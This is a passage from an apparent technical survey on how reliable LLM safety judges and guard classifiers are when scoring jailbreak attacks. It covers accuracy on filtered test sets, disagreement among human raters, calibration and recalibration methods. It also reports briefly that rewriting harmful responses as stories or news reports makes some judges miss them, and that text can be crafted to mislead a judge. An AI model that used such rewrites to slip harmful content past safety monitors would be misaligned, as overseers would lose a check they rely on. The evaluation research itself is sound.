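- 40 are harmful.
- 160 look harmful but aren't.

The first judge flags 200 of 10,000 responses, and people label those 200 as 40 harmful responses and 160 harmless lookalikes. A second judge correctly passes the other 9,800, which are easy to judge, and flags 36 of the 40 harmful responses, but it also wrongly flags 128 of the 160 lookalikes. It is right on 98.7% of all the responses. On a sample of the labelled responses with equal numbers of harmful ones and lookalikes, its accuracy is only 55%, because it is right on 90% of the harmful ones and 20% of the lookalikes.

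AUROC has the same problem, because the filter removed the harmless responses that would have been easiest to rank below the harmful ones. The data are also insufficient to calculate any judge's overall recall, because nobody labelled the harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, including any that another judge would have caught.

These errors still matter for attack success rates. In the example, the second judge is 98.7% accurate, but it flags 164 responses when only 40 are harmful, so the measured success rate is about four times too high.

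Human labelling errors are unlikely to explain the poor results. The researchers reviewed 90 of the outside annotators' labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful. If 5% of all labels were wrong at random, a perfect judge would still score about 90% on the balanced set.

Combining judges didn't solve the problem either, because they tended to make the same mistakes. For several requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. The paper also reports that when three judges were wrong about a response, the fourth was right only 17% to 30% of the time, well below its usual accuracy.

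### The same content in another style

A judge can also change its verdict when only the style of a response changes. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 labelled responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them in three styles. A human annotator then labelled the new versions without seeing the judges' verdicts and agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. The share of harmful responses that each judge missed changed as follows:

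| Judge | Original | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 4% | 2% |

Rewriting the responses as bullet lists changed these rates by no more than two percentage points. There were only 50 harmful responses, so each one counts for two points and small differences mean little. But the HarmBench classifier missed 18 of the stories and only 6 of the originals, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. A model that tends to answer in stories could therefore look safer than it is. Both Eiras and colleagues and Gao showed that people can also deliberately write text that misleads a judge without removing the harmful content.

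Five of these studies measured the HarmBench classifier's accuracy, and their results show how much the choice of test set matters:

| Test | Responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *HarmBench* | Its validation set | 93.2% |
| Gao | Almost the same set, compressed classifier | 90.1% |
| Mu | 400 responses, refusals included | 88.3% |
| Eiras and colleagues | 100 responses, half harmful | 83% |
| Eiras and colleagues | The same responses rewritten as stories | 75% |
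| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Plain requests to a large Gemma model, flagged by StrongREJECT | 58% |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Plain requests to Llama-3.1-8B, flagged by StrongREJECT | 45% |

The labelling rules also differed somewhat between these tests, so harder responses don't explain all of the drop. Still, citing the 93% to justify using the classifier on a new attack assumes that the new responses resemble the old ones.

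### Stronger judges

The four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* all date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models often agree well with people, though the checks tend to be small. Many papers measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a judge and a person each call 20% of the responses harmful and agree on 90% of all responses. They would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.69.

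*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether responses in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two gave useful harmful content. Claude's agreement with one human labeller on 185 responses was a kappa of 0.86. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3Guard matched the human majority on 95 of 100 final answers. All 100 answers came from one model responding to undisguised requests, so the result is weak evidence of Qwen3Guard's accuracy on jailbreaks.

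GPT-5 did less well in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), a study of models that read both images and text. Its kappa was 0.68 with human annotators, but 0.82 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.83 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper treats the agreement between models as further evidence that GPT-5 is reliable, but this evidence is weak because models can share mistakes. In *HarmBench*, a second classifier built from a different base model repeated 26 of the main classifier's 41 errors, although the two had some training data in common.

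Newer judges can also disagree sharply with each other. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, scored the same attacks with Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, an open OpenAI model that reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by about 30% on two of the attacked models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. An older GPT judge's agreement with human labels was also especially low on outputs from DeepSeek and Qwen3.

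All the judges in a comparison can miss the same kinds of unsafe response. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven judges on Chinese responses. They differed in how they balanced misses against false alarms, but all seven missed most of the unsafe responses to two kinds of disguised request.

A more capable judge also doesn't necessarily follow the definition of harm in its prompt. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 models as judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Explaining recent slang in the prompt raised their F1 scores by 0.06 on average, so they could use new information. But when the prompt's definition of unsafe changed, the judges mostly kept applying their own definition. Rewriting the rubric may therefore do little to fix a judge whose default definition of harm differs from the researcher's.

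The strongest models can also be impractical to use as judges. Biskupski and Kleber had to drop OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini because content filters blocked the harmful text the models were supposed to judge. Mu used a model without safety training, partly so that the judge wouldn't refuse.

### Are grades and stated confidence calibrated?

Researchers can check whether a judge's rubric grade matches the grade people would give, even though the grade isn't a probability. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), model judges and three annotators graded the severity of harm in 80 sampled items from 1 to 5. Judges and annotators gave exactly the same grade 86.7% of the time for final responses and 84.7% of the time for the models' written reasoning. The figure for reasoning was slightly higher than the annotators' agreement with each other (80.9%).

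Judges' scores can also be useful for comparisons but wrong in absolute terms. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human raters on customer-service conversations. The two judges' relative assessments often matched those of the human raters, but their absolute scores didn't, and they recorded far fewer safety events. These were not jailbreak tests, but a judge that undercounted successful jailbreaks in the same way would make every attacked model look safer than it is, even if it ranked the models correctly.

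*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic has never provided token probabilities for Claude and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so users can only measure these models' confidence by asking for it. Hsiao asked model judges to decide whether summaries and other texts were faithful to their sources and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. With a standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a calibration error of 8.9%. The error fell to 3.8% when Hsiao warned the model that it had been overconfident and asked it to argue both sides before deciding.

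Hsiao's result is much better than the errors of 34% to 54% that Wang and colleagues found when models stated their confidence in social science ratings. The tasks and the definitions of a correct answer differ, so the gap doesn't measure progress, but the result does show that calibration depends on the prompt as well as the model. The new prompt also made older models less accurate, though not the newest ones, so a prompt that works for one judge may harm another.

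Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked thirteen judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the probability that answers were correct in eight areas such as mathematics, coding and summarisation. The main experiment used eight small judges, whose Brier scores ranged from 0.125 to 0.875. Their average was 0.414, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 0.5. A correction fitted to one task could fail on another, and sixteen labels from the new task were more useful than a correction fitted to a different task.

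There is less evidence on jailbreaks themselves. *ObjexMT* (2025) gave six models conversations containing jailbreaks and asked them to work out what the attacker wanted. The calibration error of the models' stated confidence ranged from 0.206 to 0.417. Identifying an attacker's goal is a different task from deciding whether the attack succeeded, so these figures don't measure how well calibrated a judge's verdicts are.

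*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) attacked 12 models, had a judge score the replies, and rechecked a tenth of them, about 80 per model. Across models, the judge's average confidence correlated only weakly (0.31) with its agreement with the recheck. The paper concludes that confidence can't be used to identify unreliable verdicts. With only 12 models, however, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.32 to 0.75, so a fairly strong relation remains possible. Per-model averages also can't show whether the judge was less confident on the particular replies it got wrong.

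In the same study, agreement (kappa) fell as the attack success rate rose, with a correlation of −0.96. It was lowest, at 0.71, for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model whose replies were incoherent 31% of the time. The most vulnerable models were also the smallest, so their garbled answers may explain the lower agreement. Either way, checking a judge on replies from a robust model could overstate how well it handles replies from a vulnerable one.

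## Whose judgement should a harm score match?

Researchers calculated all the accuracy figures for judges by treating human labels as the truth. But people often disagree about harm, and whether a score counts as calibrated can depend on how researchers combine several opinions into one label.

Suppose a detector gives 100 responses a score of 0.7 and another 100 a score of 0.2. In a large crowd of readers, 70% object to each response in the first group and 20% to each in the second, so the scores match the crowd exactly. If researchers label the responses by majority vote, all of the first group are labelled harmful and none of the second are. The scores are then off by 0.30 and 0.20, for an ECE of 0.25. A detector that gave scores of 1 and 0 instead would match the majority vote perfectly, but its scores would be off from the share of objectors by the same amounts.

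A majority verdict is called a *hard label*, and the share of raters who chose each answer is a *soft label*. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024), which trains hate speech detectors on soft labels, warns that hard labels discard disagreement among raters and can make a model too confident.

The number of raters matters too. If raters vote independently, the same detector gets these results:

| Raters per response | Labelled harmful at score 0.7 | Labelled harmful at score 0.2 |
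|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20% |
| 3 | 78% | 10% |
| 5 | 84% | 6% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% |

The detector is perfectly calibrated when one randomly chosen rater judges each response. Its calibration looks worse with each rater the researchers add, even though its scores and the raters' opinions stay the same.

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed the same effect on real data, using questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 votes on each. A classifier that always gave the exact vote shares would have an ECE of 0.25 against the majority label, worse than a real language model's 0.14. Recalibration cut the real model's ECE to 0.03, but the average distance between its probabilities and the vote shares only fell from 0.26 to 0.22.

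Baan and colleagues recommend comparing scores with vote shares item by item, which requires many raters per item. With five raters, the standard error of a share can be as high as 0.22. Few safety datasets have much smaller standard errors, but in *DICES Dataset* (2023), 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety, which brings the standard error below 0.05.

### How much people disagree

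*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* surveyed 17,280 people in the United States, who each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a five-point scale, and all five chose the same point for only 15% of the comments. That figure exaggerates the disagreement on ordinary comments, because the researchers oversampled comments that people were likely to dispute.

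Some of the differences were related to people's identities and experiences. After adjusting for other traits, LGBTQ+ participants had 1.64 times the odds of rating a comment at least moderately toxic. If 30% of other participants gave a comment that rating, about 41% of LGBTQ+ participants would. The odds were higher for people who considered religion very important (1.84 times) and for those who had been targets of toxic content (1.48 times), but lower for people who had seen others targeted (0.78 times). Men and women didn't differ significantly.

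Individuals differed more than groups did. A single Perspective cut-off predicted which comments people would rather not see with 37% accuracy. Separate cut-offs for demographic groups raised accuracy to at most 44%, while one for each person raised it to 68%. However, the researchers appear to have chosen and tested each personal cut-off on the same 20 ratings, which would inflate the gain.

People disagree about model outputs as well. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and a model judge labelled the same 1,050 prompt-response pairs. One person marked 161 pairs as harmful, the other marked 103, and the judge marked 163. These counts and the reported agreement rates imply that the judge's precision was 85% measured against the first person's labels and 58% against the second's.

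Raters for *DisaBench* (2026), a test of disability-related harms, disagreed on 27% of 525 prompt-response pairs, and their average kappa was only 0.31. When they rated the prompts, their median harm ratings ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order. In this respect they resembled detectors with similar discrimination but different calibration.

*PluriHarms* (2026) found that such disagreement is partly systematic. For example, a risk to children raised a prompt's harm rating by different amounts depending on the rater's ethnicity, sexual orientation and politics, though these differences were small.

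In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 models rated the harmfulness of stereotypes and typically agreed with one another more than people did. Gemini and Gemma models consistently gave lower harm ratings than people, while several OpenAI models gave ratings close to the human average. Changing the judge can therefore change the standard of harm, even if every judge is consistent.

### Disagreement and mistakes

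*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates three reasons why ratings vary. Raters may interpret an item differently, they may make careless mistakes, or they may have to pick one answer when they consider two reasonable.

Suppose 40 of 100 raters consider a response harmful, 40 consider it harmless, and 20 think either answer is defensible. If the undecided raters must choose and all pick "harmful", the majority label is harmful by 60 to 40, but if they all pick "harmless", it is harmless by the same margin. A judge that reproduces the raters' 40/40/20 split but assigns the undecided 20 to the other label will look inaccurate.

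Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters select every answer they find reasonable. In the final version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, they tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by standard validation performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with the multiple-answer method.

Plain mistakes by annotators are common enough to matter. The DICES researchers flagged 19 of their 123 raters as unreliable. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had annotators relabel WildGuardMix prompts that a strong guard model had apparently got wrong. Training on the new labels instead of the originals raised the average F1 score on other data from 0.800 to 0.811. The new labels were also open to dispute, since the annotators' kappa on these borderline prompts was 0.55.

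Labelling mistakes distort a judge's measured sensitivity most when harm is rare. Suppose 100 of 2,000 responses are harmful and the human labels are wrong at random 5% of the time. People will then label 190 responses as harmful, of which 95 are harmful and 95 are harmless. A perfect judge flags all 100 harmful responses, but these include only 95 of the 190 that people labelled harmful. Its measured sensitivity is therefore 50%, although its measured accuracy is 95%.

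### Two rules for a successful jailbreak

Even careful raters will label the same response differently if they follow different rules. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, raters judged whether the model was willing to comply and ignored whether the content was correct, so malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful. For *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, raters had to imagine being a malicious actor and grade how much the response would help them in that role. They had to look for subtle factual errors and give useless answers the same lowest grade as refusals.

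The two rules agree on clear refusals and on complete, working answers, but can differ in between:

| Response to a request for malware | Willingness rule | Usefulness rule |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Harmless | Lowest grade |
| Provides working code | Harmful | Highest grade |
| Provides code that can't run | Harmful | Low or lowest grade |
| Avoids the request but reveals a useful detail | Probably harmless | Partial credit |

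Suppose a model gives 60 refusals, 25 working answers and 15 willing but useless ones, and a judge flags all 40 responses that aren't refusals. Under the willingness rule, the judge is always right and the attack success rate is 40%. Under the usefulness rule, the true rate is 25% and the judge's precision is 62.5%. If the judge gave all 40 flagged responses a score of 1, those scores would be calibrated under the first rule and far too high under the second.

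In jailbreak tests, models often comply but give useless answers. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* found that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable. An earlier study had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. When the StrongREJECT researchers tried to reproduce this result, the answers were mostly empty or incoherent.

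However, the difference in rules doesn't easily explain the judges' poor results in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. A useful answer is nearly always a willing one, so if the StrongREJECT judge had flagged responses correctly, the raters would have called most of them harmful. They called only 22% of them harmful.

The willingness rule makes sense for testing whether safety training held, because a more capable model might be equally willing and get the details right. The usefulness rule is better for estimating what an attacker could gain now, but it is harder to apply, since raters need to know whether an answer would work. StrongREJECT made that easier to judge by including only questions that someone with internet access could answer well in under an hour.

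### Calibration within groups

A detector can be calibrated for every group of comments and still treat harmless comments in one group much worse. Suppose it gives every comment a score of 0.8 or 0.2 and flags those with 0.8. The scores are calibrated both for comments that mention an identity group and for those that don't:

| | Mentions an identity | No mention |
|---|---|---|
| **Score 0.8** | 400 toxic, 100 harmless | 80 toxic, 20 harmless |
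| **Score 0.2** | 100 toxic, 400 harmless | 180 toxic, 720 harmless |
| **Prevalence** | 50% | 26% |
| **False positive rate** | 20% | 2.7% |
| **Toxic comments missed** | 20% | 69% |

The detector is about seven times as likely to flag a harmless comment if the comment mentions an identity. Making the error rates equal would break the calibration. If, among comments that don't mention an identity, the detector also flagged 80% of the toxic ones and 20% of the harmless ones, it would flag 208 toxic and 148 harmless comments, so only 58% of the comments it scored 0.8 in that group would be toxic.

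This is an example of a known impossibility result in research on algorithmic fairness. Let $\pi$ be a group's prevalence, $a$ the average score of its toxic comments, and $b$ the average score of its harmless ones. If the scores are calibrated within the group, their overall average must equal the prevalence:

$$\pi a + (1-\pi)\,b = \pi, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{b}{1-a} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

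If a detector is calibrated in two groups that have the same $a$ and the same $b$, the groups must also have the same prevalence, unless the detector is perfect ($a = 1$ and $b = 0$). So when prevalence differs, an imperfect detector that is calibrated in both groups must have different average scores across the groups for toxic comments, harmless comments or both. Using a different cut-off for each group can equalise the false positive rates, but then two comments with the same score may get different verdicts.

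Hartmann and colleagues describe how harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests. If many other comments that mention gay people are abusive, a classifier that reacts mainly to the word "gay" could make this error and still be calibrated across all comments containing the word. It would not be calibrated for the subset in which people describe themselves, because almost none of those comments are toxic.

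The impossibility result doesn't make this error unavoidable. A classifier that could tell self-descriptions from attacks would have a lower false positive rate without missing more abuse. Checking calibration only for broad groups can hide the problem, so harmless identity mentions are also worth testing directly.

### One policy or many raters

A fixed policy can settle whose judgement counts. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that discussing a judge's accuracy is not meaningful until someone has defined success. Where a regulation or company policy applies, they suggest using an expert's ruling on whether the response violates it. Two laboratories can then apply the same standard, and their results depend less on whom they hired as raters. When raters disagree, an expert can check who misread the policy.

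With such a standard, a vote share can be the probability that a label is correct, not only a description of what the raters thought. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) calls vote shares calibrated if they match how often the answers they favour are right. If 60% of raters say that each of 100 responses violates the policy, experts should confirm about 60 violations.

But a precise policy can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". They also note that contested harms such as stereotyping and hate speech are especially hard to define clearly.

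For those harms, there is a good case for reporting the spread of opinions, because a majority vote can hide the objections of the people most affected. Suppose a response insults a group that makes up 10% of the raters. If everyone in that group objects and 20% of the others do, only 28% object overall, so the majority vote labels the response harmless. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) found a similar effect in simulated five-person panels rating AI-generated images. South Asian, Latinx and Black panels flagged 24 to 28 biased prompt-image pairs that panels of other raters marked safe.

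The spread mixes real differences in values with careless mistakes, and a developer can't use it alone to decide which responses to block. A fixed policy seems the better main standard for attacks that seek instructions for crimes, while toxicity and stereotyping need the spread as well. Even with two annotators, researchers can report a rate for each. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, those rates would be 15.3% and 9.8%, a disagreement that can't be seen in the judge's single figure of 15.5%.

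## What does recalibration change, and what does it leave alone?

Recalibration adjusts a detector's scores after training so that they match observed frequencies. The detector stays the same, and a small function converts each of its scores into a new one.

In the earlier example of twenty responses, ten have a score of 0.95, of which seven are harmful, and ten have a score of 0.10, of which one is harmful. The obvious correction is to turn every 0.95 into 0.70 and leave the low scores alone:

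| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.125 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.181 | 0.150 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Average score | 52.5% | 40% |
| Share flagged at a cut-off of 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Share actually harmful | 40% | 40% |

The average score now equals the true rate of harm, but the share of flagged responses is still ten points too high, because both 0.95 and 0.70 are above 0.5.

### Corrections fitted to labelled data

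*Temperature scaling* has a single adjustable number, the temperature $T$. It works on the logit of the harm score, $z = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, which for a guard model is the difference between the logits of "unsafe" and "safe". The new score is

$$s' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{z}{T}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes scores towards 0 and 1. Researchers usually choose the $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on a human-labelled sample.

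Temperature scaling never changes a verdict at a cut-off of 0.5. The function $\sigma(x)$ is at least 0.5 exactly when $x$ is zero or more, and dividing $z$ by a positive $T$ doesn't change its sign, so $s'$ is at least 0.5 exactly when $s$ is. An attack success rate counted from these verdicts therefore stays the same, even if calibration improves. At other cut-offs, the verdict can change. With $T = 2$, for example, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81, which no longer passes a cut-off of 0.9.

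A single temperature also can't fix every kind of miscalibration. For the twenty responses, the temperature with the lowest NLL is almost exactly 2, which turns 0.95 into 0.81 and 0.10 into 0.25. The NLL falls from 0.630 to 0.523 and the Brier score from 0.181 to 0.168, but ECE rises slightly, from 0.125 to 0.132, because the low scores were already calibrated and temperature scaling can't lower the high scores without raising the low ones. The average score moves from 52.5% to 53.2%, further from the true rate.

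Temperature scaling cannot move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. Election tweets with a Perspective score of 0.7 had only about a 20% chance of being toxic, and no temperature would bring their score below 0.5. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a small Llama model's stated confidence in question answering had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.568, which temperature scaling cut only to 0.302. The remaining error is about what one would expect if a fifth of the answers were right and the scaling had pulled every score to roughly 0.5. Platt scaling cut the original error to 0.008.

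*Platt scaling* adds a second number, $b$, which shifts all the logits up or down:

$$s' = \sigma(az + b)$$

Platt scaling, which replaces a score's log-odds $z$ with $az + b$, also needs a labelled sample. Temperature scaling is the special case with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. For the twenty responses, $a = 0.59$ and $b = -0.90$ change a score of 0.95 to 0.70 and leave a score of 0.10 unchanged.

Because of this shift, Platt scaling can change verdicts at the 0.5 threshold. With these values, an old score of 0.82 becomes 0.5, so a response that scored 0.75 would go from flagged to passed. None of the twenty responses had an old score between 0.5 and 0.82, so their verdicts stay the same.

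*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability of harm, without assuming a formula for the curve. The usual algorithm sorts the labelled responses by score and starts by giving each one its label, 0 or 1, as its value. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging neighbours until no value is higher than the next. Suppose five responses, from lowest score to highest, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third are out of order, so both become 0.5, and the result is 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

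These values add up to 3, the number of harmful responses. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that isotonic regression preserves the mean of the labelled sample exactly, which is useful for estimating a rate. The example also shows the method's main weakness, because the lowest-scoring response gets a probability of 0 based on one label. Isotonic regression can change verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 and can give the same value to responses that had different scores.

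In tests on the combined scores of several model judges, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that isotonic regression overfitted when the scores took only a few values. It calls Platt scaling the most robust default. Recalibration can also do little to change the verdicts based on such scores. *ConformalGuard* (2026) notes that neither temperature scaling nor isotonic regression creates new places to put a cut-off in this case. If a guard gives every response either 0.01 or 0.99, the only useful cut-off is between those two scores, whatever values recalibration gives them.

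### Corrections that need no labels

Liu and colleagues also tested two methods for cases where nobody has labelled suitable data. In *contextual calibration*, the researcher gives the guard an input with no content, such as a single space, and records the resulting probability of each verdict. The method then divides the probabilities for real inputs by the blank ones. If $s_0$ is the harm score of the blank input, and the two results are rescaled to add up to one, then

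$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \Big/ \frac{s_0}{1-s_0}$$

The new score is at least 0.5 exactly when $s$ is at least $s_0$, so the method moves the cut-off from 0.5 to the score of a blank input. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a harm score of 0.5%, so contextual calibration lowers its cut-off for flagging prompts from 50% to 0.5%.

*Batch calibration* works the same way but replaces $s_0$ with the detector's average score over a batch of unlabelled items from the data of interest, so a response gets an "unsafe" verdict if its score is above the batch average. The average for the twenty responses is 0.525, so close to 0.5 that almost nothing changes. But if every item in a batch is harmful, those that score below the average still get a "safe" verdict.

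The five methods compare as follows:

| Method | Data needed | Can it change a verdict at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Labelled sample | No |
| Platt scaling | Labelled sample | Yes |
| Isotonic regression | Labelled sample, preferably large | Yes |
| Contextual calibration | A blank input | Yes |
| Batch calibration | Unlabelled items from the new data | Yes |

Recalibration without labels can't guarantee calibration. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a detector that gives every response the same score. Suppose a quarter of the responses are harmful in one world and three quarters are in another. The unlabelled data are identical in both worlds, so any method that uses only those data outputs the same probability in both, and that probability is off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

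### Small gains for guards, large gains for general models

Liu and colleagues applied three of the methods to the guards they had tested. They fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and used it on all the other datasets. Averaged over the guards, ECE barely improved:

| | ECE, prompts (six guards) | ECE, responses (nine guards) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 21.1% | 21.3% |
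| Temperature scaling | 20.5% | 19.8% |
| Contextual calibration | 21.5% | 26.4% |
| Batch calibration | 25.7% | 21.4% |

Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of eight of the nine guards on responses. It raised the ECE of MD-Judge, the best calibrated of them, from 11.4% to 14.5%. MD-Judge wasn't overconfident before scaling, so softening its scores probably made it underconfident. Results were also mixed on jailbreak responses, where Llama Guard 3's ECE fell from 20.8% to 8.8% but Aegis-Guard Permissive's rose from 12.1% to 16.7%.

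Contextual calibration improved five of the six guards on prompts, but WildGuard got so much worse that the average did too. With the cut-off at 0.5%, WildGuard's ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most prompts are harmless. On SimpleSafetyTests, where all prompts are harmful, its ECE fell from 4.4% to 0.2%. Batch calibration instead raised it to 25.2% on that dataset.

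Hu got much better results from temperature scaling with the six general models in Safety-Flag. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the pooled items, measured ECE on the other half, and repeated this for 20 random splits:

| Model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 19.8% | 3.5% | 6.0 times |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 16.9% | 3.7% | 5.0 times |
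| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 19.4% | 5.1% | 4.1 times |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 12.5% | 3.8% | 3.5 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 36.8% | 11.8% | 3.2 times |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.8% | 2.8 times |

These are large corrections. At Llama's temperature of 9.0, a score of 0.999 becomes 0.68. But none of Llama's verdicts change, so it still flags 85% of the harmless items.

The two studies differ most obviously in the data used for fitting. Hu's two halves came from the same seven benchmarks, which is consistent with Guo and colleagues' assumption that the fitting and test data have the same distribution. Liu and colleagues fitted on one dataset and tested on others.

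An extra experiment by Liu and colleagues helps to separate this from the difference in models. They refitted the temperatures of three guards on 100 items from the training part of WildGuardMix, then tested them on its test part:

| Guard and task | ECE before | Fitted on XSTest | Fitted on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 2, prompts | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
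| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama Guard, responses | 14.2% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Llama Guard 2, responses | 12.8% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, responses | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

Matching data helped in every case and turned two losses into gains. But it reduced ECE by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4, compared with 2.8 to 6.0 in Safety-Flag, so matching data explains only part of the gap. The smaller sample is unlikely to explain the rest, since 100 labels are usually enough to fit one number reasonably well.

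A more likely reason is that these guards' errors are lopsided. On the WildGuardMix prompts, Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful items but flagged only 2.4% of the harmless ones. Given that dataset's mix of harmful and harmless items, about 93% of its "unsafe" verdicts were right, compared with about 67% of its "safe" verdicts. A temperature high enough to correct the confidence of the "safe" verdicts would make the "unsafe" ones underconfident. The Safety-Flag results fit this explanation, because the two models with the most lopsided errors, OLMo and Llama, had the smallest reductions. Platt scaling could correct the two kinds of verdict by different amounts.

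How the studies measured ECE probably matters too. Hu pooled the benchmarks, which can lower ECE and seems to have done so for OLMo. Hu has also released item-level scores for four guards, so other researchers could fit both kinds of model on the same items and measure them the same way.

Afrin and Shihab also measured the risk of recalibrating model judges on the wrong data. When they fitted a correction on one task and applied it to another, Platt scaling made the Brier score worse than no correction in 34% of cases, and temperature scaling did so in 13%. Fitting a temperature on sixteen labels from the new task instead made the score worse in only 9%. Platt scaling is more flexible than temperature scaling, which lets it learn more about the old task that isn't true of the new one.

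Platt scaling's shift can also make decisions worse by changing verdicts. In one test, a judge accepted an answer if its confidence was at least 0.5 and otherwise abstained, which carried a penalty. Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average penalty per decision from 0.507 to 0.728.

### Setting a cut-off from costs

Recalibrated scores are useful when someone wants to choose a cut-off other than 0.5. Suppose a false alarm costs $C_{\text{FA}}$ and a miss costs $C_{\text{miss}}$. If a response is harmful with probability $p$, flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{FA}}$, and passing it has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Flagging is at least as cheap when

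$$p \ge t^* = \frac{C_{\text{FA}}}{C_{\text{FA}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/11, or about 0.09.

The rule works only if the score is a real probability. Suppose a service suspends users automatically and counts a false alarm as four times as bad as a miss, so its cut-off is 0.8. With the original scores, it would flag the ten responses that score 0.95, resulting in three false alarms and one miss, for a weighted error of 13 (3 × 4 + 1). After recalibration, those ten responses score 0.70, so the service would flag nothing and miss all eight harmful responses, for a weighted error of 8.

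Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, worked out how much an uncalibrated score costs in general. If $c(s)$ is the true share of harmful items at score $s$, and correct verdicts cost nothing, the avoidable cost per item is

$$(C_{\text{FA}} + C_{\text{miss}})\,\lvert c(s) - t^* \rvert$$

but only where recalibration would change the decision. Everywhere else it is zero. For the ten high-scoring responses it is 5 × |0.70 − 0.80| = 0.5 each, or 5 in total, which is the difference between 13 and 8.

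Poor calibration may not make a detector's decisions any worse at a particular cut-off. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also show that moving the cut-off can produce the same decisions as recalibrating, as long as the true share of harm never falls as the score rises. In the example, the service could keep the old scores and raise its cut-off above 0.95. Either way, it needs labelled data to find the score at which the true probability of harm crosses 0.8.

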